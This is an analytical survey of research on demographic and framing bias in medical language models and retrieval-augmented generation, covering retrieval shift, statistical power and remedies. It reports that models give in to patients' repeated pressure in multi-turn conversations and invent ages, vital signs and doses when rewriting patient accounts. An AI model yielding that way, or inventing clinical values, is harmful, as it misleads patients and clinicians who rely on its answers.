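Framing had a statistically significant effect, but most of the disagreement had another cause. The verdicts differed in about 24% of pairs even when the question and the documents were identical. Some of that comes from chance in the model's answers, and some may come from errors by the model that judged them. A patient who asks once cannot tell that asking again might lead to a different conclusion.

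The baseline leaves open how much of the extra 4.2 points comes from framing itself. The formula for the expected flip rate extends to four possible verdicts, giving an expected disagreement of

average disagreement of each question with itself + ½ Σ (p − q)²

where p and q are the probabilities of a given verdict for the positive and the negative question. Yun and colleagues measured self-disagreement only for the positive questions, where it was 23.8%. If the negative questions were equally stable, the extra 4.2 points would correspond to a typical shift of about 20 percentage points from one verdict to another, which is large. But "Does X not work for Y?" is an awkward question that may produce less stable answers. If the negative questions disagreed with themselves 32.2% of the time, the average would be 28.0%, and that would account for all the disagreement without any consistent effect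 of framing.

The measure also weights all disagreements equally, so a change from "higher" to "uncertain" counts as much as one from "higher" to "lower", although only the second is a contradiction.

The effect of framing was larger in conversations, and it tended to grow from turn to turn for most models, with GPT-5.1 and one version of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, as exceptions. By the fourth turn, the patient in the positive version thanks the model for its advice and plans to go ahead with the treatment, while the patient in the negative version plans to avoid it. Both speak as if the model had already recommended their choice. These conversations therefore test both whether a model reacts to wording and whether it gives in to repeated pressure.

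The models drew different conclusions from much the same papers when a question was framed in opposite ways, so a reader would not notice the problem from the citations. The overlap between the sources cited in two answers was at most 0.04 lower with opposite framings than when the same question was repeated, and the answers were nearly as similar in wording.

Yun and colleagues also rewrote some of the questions at about a fifth-grade reading level. Agreement fell from 75.5% to 71.9% with plain language and from 76.1% to 71.5% with technical language. The two drops did not differ significantly, so the study found no evidence that plain wording made the models more susceptible to framing.

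That result applies only when the documents are fixed. In one pair, the technical question is about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma", and the plain version is about "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". With the trial abstracts already in the prompt, a model can infer what the plain question refers to. BM25 would have to find those abstracts first, and the plain version contains none of the technical terms most likely to identify them. An embedding-based retriever could connect "womb" with "uterine", but it could not recover the type of cancer or the choice of treatment, because the plain question specifies neither.

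## Whether retrieval raises or lowers bias in the answers

Some papers on medical RAG treat it as established that retrieval makes demographic bias worse. In their survey of earlier work, Yun and colleagues write that RAG "can inadvertently amplify demographic biases". They cite Ji and colleagues' study of medical RAG systems and *A large language model-based clinical decision support system for syncope recognition* (Levra, Gatti and colleagues, 2024), which concerns fainting patients in emergency departments. Yun and colleagues' own experiment cannot test the claim, because they supplied documents with every question and never varied the patient's identity.

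To test for amplification, a researcher has to give the same model the same counterfactual pairs twice, once with retrieved documents and once without:

effect of retrieval = (gap with documents) − (gap without documents)

A positive result means that retrieval widens the gap, and a negative result that it narrows the gap. The gap can be the difference in average accuracy between groups or the amount by which the flip rate exceeds its baseline, and retrieval may change one without changing the other.

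*Who Benefits from RAG?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison outside medicine, for tasks such as generating titles and articles. For each setting, it measures the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups of queries. Military history had the smallest gap of the topics compared, both with and without retrieval. Someone who tested only the RAG system might have credited retrieval with a pattern the model already showed without it.

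### The two papers behind the claim

Levra and colleagues trained BERT, an older type of language model that can classify text but does not write answers, to recognize syncope (fainting) in about 15,000 Italian emergency records. Given one record of syncope and one of another condition, the Italian version of BERT ranked the syncope record higher about 95% of the time when trained on triage notes alone, and about 98% of the time when trained on the medical history as well.

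The fainting paper's abstract mentions no document search and no comparison between demographic groups. Its classifier reads a single patient's record and has no retrieval step, so the paper is not evidence that retrieval amplifies bias. Ji and colleagues also cite the paper, which may be why it was linked to this subject.

Ji and colleagues' paper is at least about the right topic, but its abstract raises amplification only as a possibility and a reason for doing the study. It says that RAG systems "may unintentionally propagate or amplify biases". Yun and colleagues cite this possibility as a finding. Their reference list dates the paper to 2026 and gives no journal or conference, although the paper first appeared in 2025.

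### What Ji and colleagues measured

Ji and colleagues tested four language models on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU) and one set with written answers (EquityMedQA). They made versions of the questions that mentioned different races and genders, retrieved 15 snippets for each version, and compared the snippets and answers across versions.

Retrieval overlap ranged from roughly 61% to 76%, meaning that two versions of a question shared about 11 to 13 of their 15 snippets. Oliveira and colleagues found a much larger shift with short, vague questions, where overlap averaged 33%. On MedMCQA, the gap in accuracy between groups was 0.13.

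The study cannot show amplification because every system in it used retrieval. The 0.13 gap could be larger than the gap the same model would have without documents, or smaller, or the same. The experiment does vary the retriever and the number of snippets, and those results for one model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, are the closest it comes to measuring the effect of retrieval:

| Retriever | Snippets | Retrieval overlap | Accuracy gap | Score |
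|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10 | 72.2% | 0.12 | 31.2% |
| BM25 | 15 | 70.8% | 0.11 | 32.0% |
| BM25 | 20 | 69.5% | 0.10 | 32.5% |
| Contriever | 10 | 65.1% | 0.08 | 33.0% |
| Contriever | 15 | 63.9% | 0.07 | 34.2% |
| Contriever | 20 | 62.7% | 0.06 | 35.4% |

In every row of the table, the gap shrinks as overlap falls, the opposite of what we would expect if retrieval shift were its main cause. The gap was also smaller with more snippets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the documents cause the unfairness. Six settings of one small model are not much evidence, and they don't justify extrapolating from ten snippets to none. Still, they are some evidence against the claim that later authors cite the paper for.

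A bigger problem is that many of the study's accuracies are near or below 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 21.3% on MedMCQA. With accuracy averaging about 21%, a gap of 0.13 would mean something like 15% for one group and 28% for the other.

The model probably scored 15% because it often failed to answer in a form that the scoring program recognized. A model with no medical knowledge would score higher by guessing. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, for instance, can run out of space before they reach a final answer. If that happened more often with some versions of a question than with others, it would create an accuracy gap that has little to do with medical judgment. A capable model would not necessarily have the same gap.

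The paper's examples of errors don't show whether retrieval raises or lowers bias either. For a question about a Hispanic woman with chest pain, the retriever returned a document about male smokers with lung disease. When a White man with mild hypertension asked which drug to take first, the retrieved guideline recommended ACE inhibitors, but the model chose a beta-blocker. For an Asian, non-binary patient with kidney disease, the retriever returned an outdated guideline on transplants in children. These are failures of search or reading, but the examples don't include the same question with a different identity, so we can't tell whether another patient would have got a better answer.

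### A majority vote that leaves a gap

Ji and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing bias, and a majority vote worked best. The system answers several demographic versions of a question and returns the most common answer. On MedMCQA, this reduced the accuracy gap from 0.13 to 0.07.

The reduction sounds like good news, but the remaining 0.07 is puzzling. Suppose that question i comes in a version for each group and that all the versions receive one shared answer. Let cᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy for every group is then

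(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ n

which is the same number whichever group it describes. The gap has to be exactly zero, however biased the model is.

One possible explanation is that the groups had different questions. If the questions about Hispanic women were harder than those about White men, a gap would remain after the vote, and part of the original 0.13 would also reflect question difficulty rather than the patient's identity. The vote may instead have pooled repeated answers to a single version, or answers to only some of the versions, which would reduce random variation without making the answers the same for every group. The paper's discussion describes "aggregating multiple demographic-perspective outputs", which better fits a vote that gives all groups one shared answer, but a shared answer could not produce the published numbers if the groups had identical questions.

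The vote may also account for only part of the improvement. In a separate test on DeepSeek-R1-8B, Ji and colleagues removed the vote but kept their other filters. The gap on MedMCQA rose from 0.07 to 0.09, and accuracy fell from 22.9% to 21.3%. On EquityMedQA, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.10. EquityMedQA scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a gap may reflect differences in phrasing as much as in the quality of the advice.

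### The same model with and without documents

*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* (NeurIPS 2025) compares a model with and without retrieval, a comparison missing from Ji and colleagues' study. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on its own and as part of MedRAG, a medical RAG system. They tried two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding-based MedCPT, with two collections, medical textbooks and the clinical reference work StatPearls.

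The researchers selected 300 gender pairs and 300 ethnicity pairs from Rawat and colleagues' DiversityMedQA. For the gender pairs, they changed only references to the main patient, so that questions such as one about a woman's father would still make sense. They scored both the model's first answer and the majority answer out of five.

Without documents, the model's first answer was right 69% to 71% of the time, whichever version of the question it received. Retrieval raised accuracy to the low or mid 70s, and no difference between groups was statistically significant with or without retrieval. The researchers conclude that retrieval improved performance "without introducing new disparities".

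How large a disparity could this test have missed? A two-proportion Z-test treats the two versions as separate samples of 300 questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 300 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 300] ≈ 0.037

and a difference has to be about 1.96 times that, or 7.3 percentage points, to count as significant. A true gap of 7 points would escape detection about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the gap would have to be about 10.5 points. Most of the accuracy gaps that earlier sections described for a simple change of label were between half a point and 5 points, so this test would probably have missed them.

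The claim about *new* disparities is weaker still, because it depends on a difference between two gaps. If the gaps with and without retrieval are independent estimates, the standard error of that difference is about 0.052. Retrieval could then have widened the gap by nearly 10 points without producing a significant result. The same questions appeared in both settings, so a paired analysis might detect a considerably smaller change.

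A paired test such as McNemar's would probably have been more sensitive for the group comparison too. If correctness changed in 15% of the 300 pairs, the standard error would be √(0.15 ÷ 300), or 0.022, and a gap of about 4.4 points would be significant. That is little more than half the gap needed with an unpaired test.

A rise from 70% to 74% on one set of 300 questions is not significant in an unpaired test. The improvement is more believable because it appeared consistently, but retrieval does not always help. In *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, retrieval raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others, including GPT-4o and a medical version of Llama 3. Accuracy in that benchmark also differed by patients' age. The researchers suspect that this partly reflects the diseases in each age group, since models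 recognized common degenerative diseases more easily than rare hormonal ones.

### A larger sample of real patients

Lunardi and colleagues tested retrieval of similar past patients from the MIMIC-III hospital database on many more cases. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 4,485 discharge summaries and asked which of four procedures each patient had undergone. Accuracy was 80% without retrieval, 92% with five retrieved patients and about 90% with more.

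With retrieval, accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point between White patients and all other patients, and between women and men. About 80% of the patients were White, so the margin of error on the ethnicity gap is roughly two points. A true gap of more than about three points is therefore unlikely. This limit is much tighter than the one from the NeurIPS study.

The mix of patients in the retrieved cases differed from the mix in the whole collection. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, the difference was 0.324 for gender and 0.172 for ethnicity with five retrieved cases, and 0.221 and 0.052 with 100. Some imbalance is expected, since five cases drawn at random will often differ from the collection they came from. But accuracy stayed nearly equal across groups at every setting, so unequal representation among the documents does not automatically produce unequal answers.

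The task made that result more likely. The model saw only the names of the retrieved patients' procedures, not their notes, so it could not pick up stereotypes from the notes. The wrong options were drawn at random from the full catalog of procedures, so a list of similar patients' procedures would often contain the right option and none of the others. That would help equally whoever the patient was. The model also had to identify a treatment that had already happened, which leaves less room for bias than deciding what treatment a patient should get.

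The study by Lunardi and colleagues also does not measure whether retrieval amplifies bias. They report gaps between groups only for the versions with retrieved cases, and give only an overall figure, 80%, for the model alone. The groups are also made up of different real patients with different illnesses, rather than counterfactual pairs that differ only in demographics.

### When guidelines make treatment more consistent

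Roy and colleagues' opioid study comes closer to the decisions that matter to patients. It builds on Q-PAIN, an older set of 55 pain vignettes in which a model must decide whether to prescribe. On these vignettes, GPT-3's probability of refusing treatment was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. Roy and colleagues found that such yes-or-no tests no longer distinguish between the newer models they evaluated, so they gave the models a wider choice of treatments.

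The models lost a large part of their accuracy when the choices were changed, and retrieved guidelines prevented most of that loss. On average, models retained 0.47 of their accuracy without guidelines and 0.85 with them, and every model retained more with guidelines. Demographic consistency also improved, except in GPT-4o-mini.

A guideline could plausibly have this steadying effect because it supplies criteria. Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model was least stable on controlled substances, where the prompt gave no criteria. When a model has no written threshold to apply, many irrelevant details may influence its answer, including the patient's identity.

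But Roy and colleagues left the patient's identity out of the search, so their result doesn't cover cases where identity changes which documents are retrieved. *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* let identity affect the search and found the opposite, with RAG systems more sensitive to demographic changes than stand-alone models. The two results suggest that documents make answers more consistent when all patients get the same ones and less consistent when the search depends on the patient's identity. This is a hypothesis, because the studies used different models, tasks and document collections. An experiment could test it by running the same pairs through the same system with and without identity in the search.

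### Equal accuracy with more changed answers

The retrieval-shift study and the NeurIPS study can also both be right, although their findings seem to conflict. Both changed the demographic details in MedQA questions. The retrieval-shift study found that retrieval made individual answers substantially more sensitive to those changes, while the NeurIPS study compared averages and found no new gaps. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, as the earlier example of 100 pairs showed.

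Suppose a model answers 300 pairs first without documents and then with them:

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 195 | 192 |
| Only version A right | 15 | 30 |
| Only version B right | 15 | 30 |
| Neither right | 75 | 48 |
| Accuracy on each version | 70% | 74% |
| Pairs in which correctness changes | 10% | 20% |

These invented numbers are consistent with both studies. With retrieval, accuracy rises by four points and the patient's identity changes the answer in twice as many pairs, but the gap between groups is zero with or without it. One team could correctly report that retrieval is accurate and fair, while another correctly reports that it doubles demographic instability.

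Accuracy figures only loosely limit how many answers could have changed. If both versions score 74%, correctness could change in anywhere from 0% of pairs, if the 26% of wrong answers fall on the same questions, to 52%, if they fall on completely different ones. The NeurIPS study's published averages are compatible with anything in that range. A count of the pairs in which only one version was right would show how far the two studies disagree.

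Cancellation can also hide harm to everyone who mentions their identity. Suppose a Black patient's question retrieves irrelevant papers about Black patients, and a White patient's question retrieves equally irrelevant papers about White patients. Both lose relevant evidence and get worse answers than a patient who mentions no race, but the gap between them is zero. Only a comparison with a version that mentions no race would reveal the loss. For gender, the NeurIPS researchers wrote male, female and genderless versions of each question.

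It is also uncertain how much of the extra sensitivity in RAG systems is a response to identity. Young and Matthews note that auditors rarely compare flip rates with a resampling baseline. Yang and colleagues made a stricter comparison when they repeated the Q-PAIN audit with GPT-2 Large, an old model. All seven group differences that were significant in the original study were significant again, and three remained so after correction for multiple tests. But for nearly every demographic effect they detected, paraphrasing the vignette or putting the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." in front of it also produced a significant effect.

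Testing neutral rewording as a control matters even more for a RAG system, because a harmless extra sentence can change which documents are retrieved as well as how the model reads the question. If neutral rewording changes the system's answers as often as changing the stated race does, a fix aimed at demographic words would miss most of the problem.

### Stereotyped documents in general-purpose tests

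Studies outside medicine also differ on whether retrieval raises or lowers bias. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, compared several RAG methods on questions involving gender, location and other attributes. They found that unfairness persists in both the retrieval and answering stages, even as accuracy improves. This finding does not show that retrieval increases unfairness, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of harm from retrieval.

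In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) compared models with and without documents and controlled what the documents contained. They collected 64,142 sentences from existing bias datasets, which pair a stereotype (such as that women can't drive) with its reverse. The models then answered questions using the ten best-matching sentences from the stereotyped half, the reversed half or the full collection.

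Many of the questions had no answer. One says that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. The right response is that this is unknown. The bias score for such questions is

100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ all questions

so zero means no lean in either direction. The table gives the scores on gender for five of the 16 models.

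| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.77 | 13.99 | 0.55 | −4.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score for all 16 models, and the increase was clearly significant for ten of them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed almost no bias without the documents, but its answers leaned heavily toward stereotypes with them.

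With the mixed collection, the score rose for eight models and fell for the other eight, and only one change was clearly significant. Someone testing only one model could have concluded that retrieval raises bias or that it lowers it, depending on the model.

Zhang and colleagues write that the reversed documents lowered bias in every model, but their detailed results show three exceptions on the unanswerable questions, including o4-mini, whose bias score more than doubled. Any mention of gender in the documents may have made some models more likely to guess.

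The documents had much less influence when the question stated the answer, for example that the man was responsible for taking notes. The choice of retriever mattered less than the documents' content, though BM25 tended to be somewhat more sensitive than the embedding-based retrievers.

### Documents combined with step-by-step reasoning

Ordinary documents can affect bias differently from collections of stereotypes. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five passages of about 250 words from either Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages. They scored its bias on three standard sets of stereotyped sentences, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Lower scores mean less bias.

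| | No documents | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

When the model answered directly, retrieval reduced nine of the ten types of bias, including race (from 2.74 to about 2.5) and gender (from 2.11 to 1.66), but socioeconomic bias rose from 2.07 to about 2.5. Retrieval also reduced bias on two other benchmarks.

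In Parihar and Cheng's results, reasoning alone barely changed the overall bias score, from 2.72 to 2.77. It raised bias substantially only in combination with documents, and adding documents to reasoning raised the scores by 0.6 to 0.8. Parihar and Cheng summarize these results too simply, as outside context helping and reasoning hurting. They also state that the benefits of retrieval persist with step-by-step reasoning, citing weaker correlations between bias and features such as negative descriptions of people, but the higher bias scores contradict this.

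Parihar and Cheng suggest that ordinary passages reduce bias in direct answers because varied context counteracts stereotypes. But both collections had about the same effect, and neither was chosen to correct bias, so any thousand words of extra text might weaken the model's preferences. Testing passages on unrelated subjects would help separate the two explanations. Parihar and Cheng also ran each test only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

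Reasoning might increase bias by drawing the model's attention to whatever the retrieved documents say about a group. About 75% of the words in the model's explanations also appeared in those documents, but this is weak evidence for that effect because almost any two texts share common words.

### How far these results apply to medicine

The size of the effects on stereotype benchmarks probably doesn't transfer to medical advice, because in those benchmarks a model guesses which person is the secretary, while the answer to a medical question usually depends on symptoms and test results. Medical document collections also contain few sentences as crude as those in Zhang and colleagues' dataset.

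The effect of missing information is more likely to carry over to medicine. Documents swayed the models most when the question did not determine the answer, and many medical decisions are like this. If a vignette describes a textbook heart attack, a document would probably change little in the advice. Whether to suggest a mental health assessment to someone with back pain is much less clear, so a retrieved paper on depression in the patient's demographic group could change the decision.

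OpenEvidence, the literature-based system for physicians, fits this pattern. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reported disparities in its mental health screening, but not in decisions that guidelines largely settle. Research on homelessness and mental illness is plentiful, so a search about an unhoused patient will easily return studies that give a reason to screen. The study did not test the same model without the literature, and several stand-alone models in Omar and colleagues' preprint had the same disparity, so the literature may have caused it, enlarged it or failed to remove it.

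Step-by-step reasoning should also be tested in medicine, since many current models reason before they answer. Parihar and Cheng's main results come from a 2024 model that reasoned only because it was prompted to, so they are a poor guide to models trained to reason. In medicine, reasoning could also help by making the model check a retrieved paper against the patient's symptoms. An experiment would need to test models with and without documents, each with and without reasoning, because neither factor alone would have predicted the result in the table.

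Real questions are also worded differently from those in the NeurIPS study, which used exam questions. Exam questions give a full history in a clinician's vocabulary, so they are easy to match with medical texts. According to Yun and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 with retrieval fully supported its answers with sources for only 30% of questions from the general public, and did better on questions from medical experts. If retrieval helps people who write like doctors more than it helps everyone else, it could raise accuracy for every group and still widen the gap between them. Researchers would not detect this by testing exam questions that differ only in a word for race or gender.

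## Remedies and what they cost

A developer can change the patient's message before the model reads it, change how the system searches for documents, or check the answers afterwards. Most remedies reduce accuracy, take more computing time or lose information, and some narrow the gap between groups without helping the worse-served group.

### Deleting identity from the input

The simplest remedy is to remove mentions of the patient's race, sex, sexual orientation or income before the model reads the case. This works by definition when the case contains a single stated cue and is otherwise neutral. Adding "The patient identifies as homosexual" lowered OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy, and software that removed the sentence would restore it.

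Testoni and Calixto still consider deletion a weak safeguard. Such details often matter for care, both people and software miss some when removing them, and a model can infer them from proxies such as family history or narrative style. They argue that a safe clinical model should handle harmless variations in its input rather than depend on perfectly cleaned text.

Deciding which details are irrelevant takes clinical judgment. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of the shortcuts models use on medical image questions, uses a language model to screen cases before anyone adds or removes an identity cue. The model's instructions are to exclude a case if answering it requires the cue, or if the change could alter the standard of care. One example cue is "The patient requires a Spanish interpreter." A strict filter might delete this sentence because it suggests ethnicity, but a patient who gets instructions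 in a language they don't understand may take a drug incorrectly.

Deleting identity words may not remove an implied cue. If "Black" is removed from a message in African American Language, the dialect remains, and Tang and colleagues found that the dialect alone lowered the ranking of the correct reply in all six retrievers they tested. They found a similar effect in political news. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each pair about the same story and angle, with one query phrased to lean left and the other to lean right. For example, one might ask whether a higher minimum wage would lift people out of poverty, and the other whether it would destroy jobs. All six retrievers favored articles that shared the query's leaning.

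Moving an identity statement instead of deleting it may help. Testoni and Calixto tried putting the statement in its own sentence and in the opening phrase, as in "A 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual". The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | "Homosexual", own sentence | "Homosexual", opening phrase | Difference from "heterosexual", own sentence | Difference from "heterosexual", opening phrase |
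|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −7.21 | −3.50 | −4.56 | −1.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.92 | −1.36 | −1.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.39 | −1.99 | −1.87 | −1.91 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.05 | −1.48 | −1.65 | −1.52 |

The opening phrase roughly halved the loss, but it greatly reduced the difference between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" only in OpenBioLLM. In the other models, it mostly removed the distraction of an out-of-place sentence, which is still a gain and has no drawback.

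### Changing the prompt or the patient's account

Singh and colleagues tested several remedies for the accuracy penalty on cases told in the patient's voice. Some only changed the prompt, while others had the model convert the patient's account into a clinical case or a fixed form and then answer from that. The table gives averages for the 11 models that could carry out every method. The penalty is accuracy on the clinical version minus average accuracy on the two patient versions.

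| Method | Clinical version | Patient versions | Penalty (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 | 57.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 | 61.6% |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 | 57.6% |
| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 | 61.2% |
| Rewriting as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 | 60.2% |
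| Fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 | 53.1% |
| Fixed form plus the original account | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 | 58.3% |
| Fixed form, reasoning agent and tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 | 50.8% |

Singh and colleagues instructed the model to ignore how patients describe their symptoms and not to let language style, health literacy or cultural framing influence its reasoning. This removed 14% of the penalty, or 22% when combined with step-by-step reasoning. With the instruction alone, the penalty shrank because accuracy on the clinical version fell, while accuracy on the patient versions barely changed. Singh and colleagues tried only one wording, and a better one might do more. Telling a model to ignore how patients describe their symptoms is also risky, because the patient's description is often the main evidence.

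Rewriting the patient's account before answering worked better. The model first turned it into a short third-person case, keeping every symptom, number, drug and remedy but leaving out money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. It then answered from that case without seeing the original. For the shopkeeper with dementia, this raised the number of models that answered correctly from 2 to 8 on the version that mentions spirits and from 2 to 5 on the one about money.

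Some of the benefit of rewriting came from restoring the exam's final question, which many patient versions had reworded. On the 207 cases where both patient versions already contained that question, rewriting narrowed the penalty by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 on the other cases.

### Raising one group or lowering the other

Rewriting and the fixed form reduced the penalty by almost the same amount, but in opposite ways:

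change in penalty = change on the clinical version − change on the patient versions

- rewriting: −1.2 − 3.9 = −5.1 points
- fixed form: −8.1 − (−3.2) = −4.9 points

Rewriting narrowed the gap mainly by improving the answers patients would get. The fixed form lowered accuracy on both kinds of text, and the gap narrowed because accuracy fell more on the clinical version. Overall, the fixed form was 7.1 points less accurate than rewriting, and less accurate in all 11 models. A hospital that tracked only the gap would consider the two methods equally good.

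The form kept about 72% of the facts in the patients' accounts, compared with 81% to 84% for rewriting. But the form had no field for exposures or home remedies, and its instructions required the model to remove references to remedies. A form with better fields might lose less, so the comparison does not prove that prose is better than structured data.

Rewriting looks less impressive when compared with step-by-step reasoning, because both methods reached 58.6% accuracy on the patient versions. Rewriting has the smaller penalty only because reasoning also improves accuracy on the clinical version. Many current models already reason before answering. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test the combination.

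### Facts that rewriting loses or invents

Rewriting preserved 96% of the facts in the clinical version, but only 84% in the socioeconomic version and 81% in the cultural version. In a sample of 100 questions, the remaining penalty was 2.0 points, and it disappeared once Singh and colleagues adjusted for lost facts. Their estimate implies that losing an additional 13.5% or so of the facts adds 0.135 × 0.21, or about 2.8 points, to the penalty. If that holds for all 1,000 questions, lost facts explain a bit more than half of the remaining 4.7-point penalty.

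The models also invented details when rewriting patient accounts. In 34% of the rewritten accounts, they gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and half of these ages were wrong by eight years or more. They added a vital sign, lab result or dose that was missing from the original in 29% of socioeconomic accounts and 19% of cultural ones. The overall rate of invention ranged from 5% for Gemma-3-12b to 39% for Ministral-8B.

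An invented blood pressure matters more in a clinic than in an exam, because it could enter the record and mislead the next doctor. Singh and colleagues recommend that clinicians always see the patient's own words and that the rewriting step state only values found in the source. Software could compare the two texts to check the numbers, but it would have more trouble spotting invented statements such as "no known drug allergies".

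Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B rarely produced usable rewrites, and its accuracy fell by 37.9 points. The averages exclude this model. Including it turns the average gain in overall accuracy from 2.2 points into a loss of about 1.2.

### Asking the model to consider equity

Some guidance on clinical AI recommends telling the model to consider diversity, equity and inclusion. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, measured a side effect of such instructions. They gave 47 models 2,000 medical questions, each in four forms: unchanged, with an equity instruction, with an irrelevant instruction, and with a neutral clinical instruction of similar length.

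With the equity instruction, 33.1% of answers mentioned demographic details that the question had not stated, compared with 0.7% for the unchanged question. The neutral instruction had a far smaller effect, so added length does not explain the increase. The rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity instruction was worded.

Most of these additions were general remarks, such as saying that a disease is more common in some group. In 0.71% of answers, the model assigned an unstated characteristic to the patient, and in 0.25% of answers, that added detail also changed the option it chose. One question concerned a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck. With the equity instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought up rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis, but it correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in the other three test conditions.

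Mardian and Liu report that added demographic content changed the chosen option in 2.4% of answers, and that 99.8% of those changes were to a wrong option. But accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. Some of the changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another, or other answers may have improved. Oddly, almost no changes led to the right answer, perhaps because the model that judged the responses was more likely to attribute a change to demographic content when the final answer was wrong.

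The experiment measured the drawbacks of an equity instruction but did not test whether the instruction made answers fairer across patient groups. A developer would need to measure both before adding such an instruction.

### Searching without the patient's identity

In a RAG system, the developer can also change the search. Researchers in medicine have tested filtering and more varied retrieval across demographic groups, but the main evidence for query rewriting and retrained retrievers comes from other fields.

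A direct way to prevent retrieval shift is to search with a purely clinical query and give the full message only to the model that writes the answer. For the Black patient with high creatinine, the system would search for how to interpret high creatinine. The word "Black" would no longer raise the ranking of papers about race-adjusted formulas, but the model would still receive the patient's race and could explain that the current formula leaves it out.

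Roy and colleagues left identity out of the search in their opioid study but did not compare this with a search that included it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Leaving identity out of the search cannot solve the whole problem, because their models sometimes gave different patients different advice even with identical documents. Dialect also remains in the query unless the system rewrites it.

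With this remedy, however, the search can miss documents for which identity matters. Clinical trials, for example, often have age limits and sometimes accept only one sex. In *Effective Matching of Patients to Clinical Trials using Entity Extraction* (2023), 28.8% of the top ten results were relevant without filters. Removing trials that did not fit the patient's age raised this to 33.5%, and also filtering by gender raised it only to about 33.7%.

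That study used age and gender as eligibility rules rather than as search terms. A medical RAG system could do the same, ranking documents by clinical content and then removing those that cannot apply to the patient. This would prevent an irrelevant paper from ranking higher just because it mentions the patient's group. It would not make a useful paper about a rash on dark skin rank higher, so the system might need a second search for questions where identity matters.

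The classifier in *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* also removes documents after the search, and it helped only partially. Fetching a longer list before filtering might recover some relevant papers that had ranked lower because of the patient's identity.

### Rewriting the search query

Many RAG systems already have a language model reword the question before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reduces four biases in retrievers: preferences for short documents, the query's exact words, answers near the beginning of a document, and repeated names. None of these biases is demographic, and the documents were not medical.

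For each bias, the researchers used 200 pairs of documents that contained the same answer but differed in one feature, such as length. They calculated the difference in retrieval scores within each pair, δ, and then the statistic

t = average of δ ÷ (standard deviation of δ ÷ √200)

A t value far from zero indicates a consistent preference. Simple rewriting reduced the average size of t from 8.72 to 4.02 (54%). The other methods had a language model write an imaginary document that answers the question, then searched with that document alone or together with the question. They reduced the average size of t by 20% to 30%.

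A smaller t does not necessarily mean a weaker preference. If the average difference stays the same but the differences become twice as variable, t falls by half. Goyal and colleagues found that simple rewriting lowered t largely by making scores more variable. It also failed when several biases acted together. The 54% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much fairer the search results became.

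Rewriting could still help patients by replacing everyday words such as "womb" with the medical terms that papers use. But the rewriting model might invent an age or a lab result, as the models in Singh and colleagues' study did, and the system would then search for papers about the wrong kind of patient.

### Retraining the retriever

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, retrained a small retriever to offset the language model's bias. They used questions with many correct answers, such as naming a famous athlete. Bias was −1 if every answer or document concerned men and 1 if every one concerned women. The bias of the whole system approximately followed a straight line:

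system bias = s × retriever bias + model bias + noise

All six language models favored men, with bias scores from −0.51 to −0.67, so even a neutral retriever would leave the system biased. To balance the answers, the retriever had to favor women, with a score between 0.32 and 0.38. The retrained retrievers performed about as well as the original on a standard search benchmark, scoring 0.519 to 0.528 compared with 0.526.

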